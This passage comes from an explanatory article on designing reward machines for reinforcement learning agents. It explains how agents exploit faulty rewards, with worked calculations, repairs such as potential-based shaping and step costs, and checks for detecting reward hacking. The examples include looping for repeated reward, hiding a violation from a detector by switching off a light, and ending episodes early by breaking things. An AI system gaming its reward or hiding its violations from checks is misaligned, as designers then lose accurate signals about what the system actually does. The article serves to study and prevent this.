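Random false reports rarely come several times in a row, so the office machine could use two extra states to require three consecutive reports of coffee before it enters u₁. With false reports on 10% of steps, waiting outside the office would then be worth only about 0.02 instead of 0.66. Fetching the coffee would still be worth at least 0.32, even though the agent would have to spend two extra steps at the station. This doesn't help with the poster, which can produce three reports in a row as easily as real coffee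 can.

Another option is to let the machine read more of what the agent observes. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces the labelling function with formulas on the transitions that test the observation directly. Agents trained this way matched the results of existing reward-machine methods. The designer no longer has to write a separate detector, but an observation that wrongly satisfies a formula has the same effect as a false report from a detector.

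Violations that the agent can hide from the detector need a response other than a larger penalty. Suppose a machine subtracts p when the detector reports that the agent has stepped on a wet floor, and the detector misses a fraction m of such steps. The expected penalty per step on a wet floor is (1 − m)p. If m is always 0.5, the designer can double p to make up for the missed violations. But if the agent can raise m to 1 by switching off the light, the expected penalty is zero however large p is.

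The machine could instead give the delivery reward only if the detector has reported a dry floor on every step. An agent that switched off the light would then lose its reward. The same change would help with a blocked camera if the camera had to confirm that its view was clear. But if a wet patch looks dry to the camera, the machine receives the same events as it would on a dry floor, so only a better detector can help.

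## Repairs, checks and lessons for writing rewards by hand

A better detector helps only with failures caused by false events. To prevent other failures, a designer can change the automaton, its constants or the actions available to the agent. These repairs usually slow learning or enlarge the automaton, and some create new ways to earn reward without doing the task.

### Rewarding only completion

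The simplest repair is to give one positive reward for the transition that completes the task, and 0 for everything else. The agent can then collect reward only once. Without discounting, the best policy is the one most likely to make the machine register success. With discounting, the agent still gives up some reliability for speed, as it did on the slippery floor. The agent also still gets the full reward if the machine registers success when the task isn't complete.

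Rewarding an agent only for completing the whole task slows learning, because an agent that explores at random gets no feedback until it first succeeds by chance. If a task has four stages and the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of getting through each, it completes the task in about one episode in 160,000.

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, trained agents on reward machines in a grid world and with a simulated robot that opens drawers and lifts boxes. With only the machine's own rewards, the grid agents averaged 0.94 out of 1 for visiting three triangles in order but 0.00 for visiting six objects under rules about their order, and the robot scored 0 on all three tasks. With extra rewards for progress, the averages rose to 0.94 on the six-object task and 0.61 out of 1 on the robot's task of uncovering and lifting a box. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' running-robot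 task, where the only positive reward comes at the end of a lap, a standard algorithm did no better than chance after 30 million steps.

### Rewarding each event once

A designer can give the machine a memory so that the agent can't collect the reward for an intermediate event twice. For one event, two states are enough. In u₀, the event gives a reward of c and moves the machine to u₁, where nothing gives a reward.

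For n events that can happen in any order, a single machine needs up to 2ⁿ states, one for each combination of events that have already happened. The designer can instead write n two-state machines and add their rewards. For ten events, that means 20 states to write and check instead of 1,024. The agent's learning problem is no smaller, since its policy still depends on the states of all ten machines. If the events must happen in a fixed order, one machine with n + 1 states is enough.

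The intermediate rewards then add up to at most the sum of their constants in any environment. But they can still distract the agent. Suppose it is carrying coffee, with γ = 0.95, and would get a reward of 5 for delivering it on the eleventh step from now. A detour of four steps lowers the discounted value of the delivery from 2.99 to 2.44. The agent therefore takes the detour for any once-only reward worth more than about 0.56 after discounting, whether or not the event that triggers it helps with the task.

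Once-only rewards also don't help the agent recover from a setback. If it drops its coffee, picking up coffee again earns nothing, and only the distant delivery reward gives it a reason to go back. In an endless task, the memories of which rewards the agent has received have to reset after each round.

### Counting without a limit

Some rules depend on how many times something has happened, not just whether it has. For example, a designer may want to reward coffee deliveries only up to the number of orders so far. A finite automaton can do this only if the number of outstanding orders is capped. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the machine. Each transition can increase or decrease a counter by a whole number, and can depend on whether the counter is zero.

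For the coffee orders, one state and one counter are enough. Each order adds 1 to the counter. If the counter is above zero, a delivery subtracts 1 and gives a reward. Otherwise, it gives nothing. This stops the agent from earning rewards for coffee that nobody ordered. But if the agent can place orders itself, it can keep earning rewards forever by ordering coffee and delivering it.

Bester and colleagues prove that a counting automaton can reproduce any reward machine using the same number of states and transitions. But the learning problem grows because the agent's state now includes the counters. In episodes of 100 steps, a counter that rises by at most 1 per step can multiply the number of possible agent states by about 100, and two such counters by about 10,000.

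Counters also make loops harder to check. An automaton with two counters can carry out any computation, so no program can decide for every such automaton whether the agent can reach a rewarded loop. A designer can still ignore the counters and search the transitions alone for loops with a positive lap reward. If the search finds none, the full automaton has none either. However, the search can also report loops that the counters rule out, such as the rewarded delivery if the number of orders were limited.

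*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses specifications that can store values, written in a language made for checking the behaviour of running software. In one task, the agent reads a number N and later has to visit a letter N times. Agents using this method learned the task for every N up to 10. Counting automata written for values up to 3 failed above 3 because each value needed its own event.

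Donnelly and colleagues also argue that if a task depends on whether an event has happened at least M times, a counting automaton needs more branches as M grows. But the definition by Bester and colleagues allows a shorter solution. The first occurrence sets the counter to M − 1, and each later one subtracts 1 until the counter reaches zero. The number of states is the same for every M.

Storing values creates its own problems. The monitor can have infinitely many states, in which case standard learning algorithms are no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. The method can also give a bonus whenever the stored specification changes, as a sign of progress. If the task is to see A any number of times and then B the same number of times, every further A changes the stored count, so an agent can keep earning bonuses by looking at A forever. A search for repeated states would miss this, as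 it would the thrown-away cups. The problem could not arise in the number task, where the agent reads N once and then counts down.

### Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by charging the agent for losing progress. The designer attaches a number Φ(u), the potential, to each machine state. A step that takes the machine from u to u′ then earns the additional reward

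γΦ(u′) − Φ(u).

Over T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

(γΦ(u₁) − Φ(u₀)) + γ(γΦ(u₂) − Φ(u₁)) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ(u_T) − Φ(u_{T−1})).

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so they all cancel. What remains is

γᵀΦ(u_T) − Φ(u₀).

Two routes of the same length between the same machine states earn the same shaping reward, however many loops they contain. In an endless run, the discounted potential of the current machine state shrinks to 0, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(u₀), without changing how the policies rank.

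*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced this method and traced some well-known failures to shaping rewards of other forms. For example, lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that was rewarded for getting the ball and vibrated against it instead of trying to score. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states it, if nothing is known about the environment or the original reward, only additions of this form are sure to preserve the optimal policies, apart from simple rescaling.

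This also fits the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates. Shaping preserves the ranking of policies, so the shaped reward cannot be hackable relative to the original.

Now take the coffee machine again, with a reward of 5 for delivery and no other reward of its own. Let the potential be 0 without coffee, 1 with coffee and 0 in the terminal state, and let γ be 0.95:

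| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Own reward | Shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee) | coffee picked up | u₁ | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| u₁ (coffee in hand) | nothing | u₁ | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| u₁ (coffee in hand) | coffee put down | u₀ | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| u₁ (coffee in hand) | coffee delivered | terminal | 5 | −1 | 4 |

Picking up the coffee and putting it down on the next step is worth 0.95 − 0.95 × 1 = 0. If the agent holds the cup for a while first, the penalties for holding it and putting it down still cancel the first reward exactly. Delivery 10 steps after the pick-up is worth 5 × 0.95¹⁰, or 2.99, the same as without shaping. The agent gets early feedback for the pick-up but cannot gain reward by repeating it.

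Shaping cannot correct a machine whose own rewards are wrong. In the earlier coffee machine, looping was worth more than delivering, and these potentials would leave both values unchanged. A designer should therefore make the machine's own rewards reflect only what the task is worth, and use potentials for guidance.

### Where an episode ends

The cancellation depends on a later step subtracting each potential that was added. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that no step follows the end of an episode, so terminal states need a potential of 0.

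Suppose a designer gives the initial state a potential of 0 and every terminal state a potential of 4, including the one the machine enters when the agent breaks a decoration. The agent can break a decoration on its second step or complete a delivery for a reward of 5 on its twentieth. With γ = 0.95, breaking the decoration gives a discounted return of 4 × 0.95² = 3.61, and the delivery gives 5 × 0.95¹⁹ + 4 × 0.95²⁰ = 3.32. The agent therefore breaks the decoration, so giving all terminal states the same potential is not enough to prevent this behavior.

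A time limit causes a similar problem because, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out, the leftover potential depends on which state the policy has reached when time runs out. If holding coffee has a potential of 6 and episodes stop after 12 steps, an agent still holding the coffee at the end keeps 6 × 0.95¹² = 3.24, which is more than the 2.99 it would get for delivering it on the eleventh step.

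The designer can treat the cut-off as a terminal state with potential 0. However, every run that fails to reach the goal then has the same return, according to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023). An algorithm that learns only from each episode's return would get no guidance from failed runs, so the designer needs one that learns from individual steps.

### Computing the potentials from the machine

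Toro Icarte and colleagues let a program choose the potentials. It treats the automaton as a small decision process in which the agent can make any event happen at will. It then computes the value v(u) of each machine state by repeating

v(u) ← the largest value, over all events, of reward + γ × v(next state)

until nothing changes. The potential is −v(u), and terminal states get 0.

For the office machine with γ = 0.9, v is 1 with coffee and 0.9 without it, so the potentials are −1 and −0.9. These potentials add 0.9 to the value of every policy, so delivery remains the best, even though the agent is now rewarded for waiting and for breaking decorations. It gets 0.09 for each step of waiting without coffee, 0.1 for each step of waiting with it, nothing for the pick-up, and 0.9 for breaking a decoration without coffee or 1 with it. From the start, waiting forever is worth 0.09 / (1 − 0.9)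 = 0.9, breaking a decoration at once is also worth 0.9, and the nine-step delivery is worth 0.43 + 0.9 = 1.33.

In two grid worlds, shaping helped ordinary Q-learning and a variant that reuses each experience for every machine state, but it did not help in the environments with continuous states. When agents had to learn several tasks with moving balls, shaping made all methods worse. The theorem covers the optimal policies but not how quickly an algorithm will find them.

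Shaping also harmed the method that trains a separate policy for each transition. Toro Icarte and colleagues are not certain why. Possibly it is because each policy is trained as if its task ended at the next machine state, where the potential is not 0. If these policies also learn from the shaped rewards, fetching coffee on step t is worth 0.9 + 0.1γᵗ⁻¹ and never fetching it is worth 0.9. Without shaping, the values are γᵗ⁻¹ and 0, so shaping reduces the advantage of fetching coffee to a tenth of what it was.

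Potentials on machine states also give no guidance before the first event. In the robot tasks of Li and colleagues, agents with such potentials scored 0, the same as agents without shaping. The successful agents used potentials that also estimated how close the robot was to causing the next event.

A designer can get the same benefit by adding the potentials to the learner's initial value estimates instead of changing the rewards. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the learner makes the same updates either way.

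### Charging for time

A step cost c makes repetition less attractive. If a lap takes T steps and has a discounted reward of w, the loop is worth nothing when

c = w(1 − γ) / (1 − γᵀ).

In the coffee reward machine that gives 1 for picking up the cup and subtracts 0.5 for putting it down, repeating this lap has a discounted value of 0.269 per step. Without discounting, the value would be the lap reward divided by the number of steps, or 0.25. The designer has to calculate the value for the fastest lap the agent can make in the environment.

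As in the earlier examples, a smaller cost can be enough to make the agent deliver, but any step cost also rewards it for ending the episode early. Suppose the machine ends the episode without a reward when the agent breaks a decoration, and the agent can do this two steps after picking up the coffee. The cost then has to lie between two limits:

| Delivery after the pick-up | Cost needed to stop the looping | Cost above which the agent breaks the decoration |
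|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.123 | 0.518 |
| 15 steps | 0.235 | 0.277 |
| 16 steps | 0.262 | 0.250 |
| 20 steps | 0.381 | 0.173 |

At distances of 16 steps or more, no step penalty makes the agent deliver the coffee. A penalty of 1 for putting the cup down solves the problem at all four distances, and the designer can then leave out the step penalty. Step penalties are better kept for tasks where time itself matters.

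### Forbidding instead of charging

With a hard constraint, a program checks the machine state before each step and blocks every action that could cause a forbidden event. If the program stops the agent from putting the cup down anywhere but the office, the coffee loop disappears, whatever the constants are. The constraint also holds during training, whereas an agent that learns from penalties has to break the rule to discover them.

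The program must predict what each action could do, so it needs a model of the environment or at least of the forbidden events. If the model omits a wet floor, the program lets the agent step onto it. If the floors are so slippery that every action might cause a violation, the agent has no permitted action left. A ban can also make the task impossible, for example if the agent is forbidden to put the cup down but has to do so to open a door.

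A penalty of minus infinity has a similar weakness. When every route carries some risk, every route has an expected return of minus infinity, and an agent that can safely stand still will do so. If standing still is risky too, every policy has the same expected return.

The designer can instead limit the probability of a violation. This limit doesn't depend on distances, but it can still lead to the wrong behavior. In the first building from the earlier example, a short cut has a 1% risk of a wet floor and a longer route has none. In the second, the only route has a 5% risk. A limit of 5% lets the agent take the unnecessary risk in the first building, but a limit below 1% keeps it from setting out in the second.

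A machine that rewards only a clean delivery, and ends the episode with 0 after a violation, works in both buildings if there is no discounting. The agent takes the safe route in the first building and sets out in the second, because a 95% chance of the reward is better than none. With discounting, the agent prefers the safe route only if γ is above about 0.9987, because that route takes 20 steps instead of 12. This machine suits rules that matter only because breaking them spoils the task. A self-driving car rewarded this way would set out in a storm, because a crash would earn no less than staying parked.

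### Checks before and during training

The following checks start with the one that takes the least work. The example is the coffee machine with rewards of 1 for picking up, −0.7 for putting down and 5 for delivering.

1. **List the loops and their lap rewards.** The search described earlier finds one loop, with a lap reward of 0.3. The designer should list transitions from a state to itself as well, since these reveal rewards for waiting, such as the merchant's compliance bonus. The search has to run before any shaping is added, because the shaped office machine has positive rewards for waiting that do no harm.

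2. **Ask which loops the agent can trigger without doing the task.** Here it can pick up and put down the same cup without leaving the coffee station, so the loop is a fault, unlike the loop in a patrol. This step also covers events that the agent can repeat many times but not forever, such as throwing away cups. It needs someone who knows the building.

3. **Solve a small model and watch the best policy.** A corridor of 11 cells and two machine states gives 22 combinations, for which value iteration finds the best policy almost at once. The designer then reads the sequence of events that this policy produces. This catches early endings, stops at partial progress and accepted penalties, which a search for loops misses. It also separates bad rewards from bad learning, since the solution doesn't depend on training. The model should include time limits, random slips and any known detector errors.

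4. **Vary the distances, probabilities and discount factor.** With the office 10 steps away and γ = 0.95, the model delivers the coffee and the machine seems sound. Other settings show the fault:

| γ | Looping forever | Delivery after 10 steps | After 15 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.54 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 2.74 | 2.03 | 1.61 |
| 0.95 | 3.44 | 3.99 | 3.32 | 2.79 |
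| 0.99 | 15.43 | 5.52 | 5.30 | 5.09 |

With the office 15 steps away, the agent delivers at a discount factor of γ = 0.9 but loops at both 0.8 and 0.95. A low discount factor reduces the value of the distant delivery, and a high one increases the value of later laps. Testing only one setting, or only the two ends of a range, can therefore miss that the agent's behavior changes with γ.

5. **During training, log task completion separately from return.** The log should use true events where possible, from the simulator's own state or a second sensor that doesn't affect the reward. This catches detector errors and loopholes in the environment that were missing from the model. The designer should also log how often each transition occurs and how long the task takes, to catch agents that loop for a while before finishing.

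Li and colleagues give an example of why the last check matters. In the robot environment, one of the methods they compared with theirs used a neural network to predict the rewards for whole tasks. The resulting agents earned high returns by the network's estimate but almost none by the true labels, so a graph of the training reward would not have revealed the failure.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma tried to automate such comparisons in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025). One of their framework's six detectors flags an episode when the ratio of training reward to true performance moves away from its normal level. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78.4% of the framework's alarms were correct, and it caught 81.7% of the hacked episodes. The researchers tuned the thresholds on the same episodes, so results elsewhere may be worse. The ratio detector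 also needs a measure of true performance, which a designer could check directly.

When only a person can judge whether the agent did the task, the designer can have people check a random sample of episodes. If 300 sampled episodes contain no failure, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of episodes fail. This result applies only to the policy that produced those episodes, so the designer has to repeat the check as training changes the policy.

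### Whether a readable reward is a safer one

Supporters of reward machines often argue that people can read them. Donnelly and colleagues contrast them with black-box reward functions and expect more precise task definitions to reduce misspecification. Li and colleagues hope that a formal language will make reward hacking less likely because the language is unambiguous once the meaning of each event is fixed, but they concede that the events themselves may be ambiguous.

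The automaton's structure allows checks and repairs that an arbitrary reward program does not. If no loop gives a positive total reward per lap, a designer can prove an upper limit on the total reward that holds in every environment. When a trained agent misbehaves, the designer can see in the log which transitions it used and change one of them without rewriting the rest.

But a reader can see a problem in an automaton that does no harm, or miss one that does. The shaped office machine rewards the agent for waiting and for breaking decorations, yet its best policy delivers the coffee. The robot-arm machine of Castanyer and colleagues looks sensible but contains a rewarded loop. A reader also can't tell from the automaton alone whether the boat's targets reappear or whether a box can block the camera's view.

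The experiments by Donnelly and colleagues and by Li and colleagues measured how well agents learn and how large the specifications are. They did not test whether people find more faults in an automaton than in ordinary code. The study by Booth and colleagues is some evidence against relying on readability, since trained participants often made mistakes with rewards of just four numbers.

Readers would learn more from an automaton if its designer also published the conditions under which it had been solved. For the machine in the checks above, these would include a discount factor of 0.95 and an office at most 14 steps from the coffee. A reader whose environment puts the office 20 steps from the coffee could then reject the machine without training an agent.
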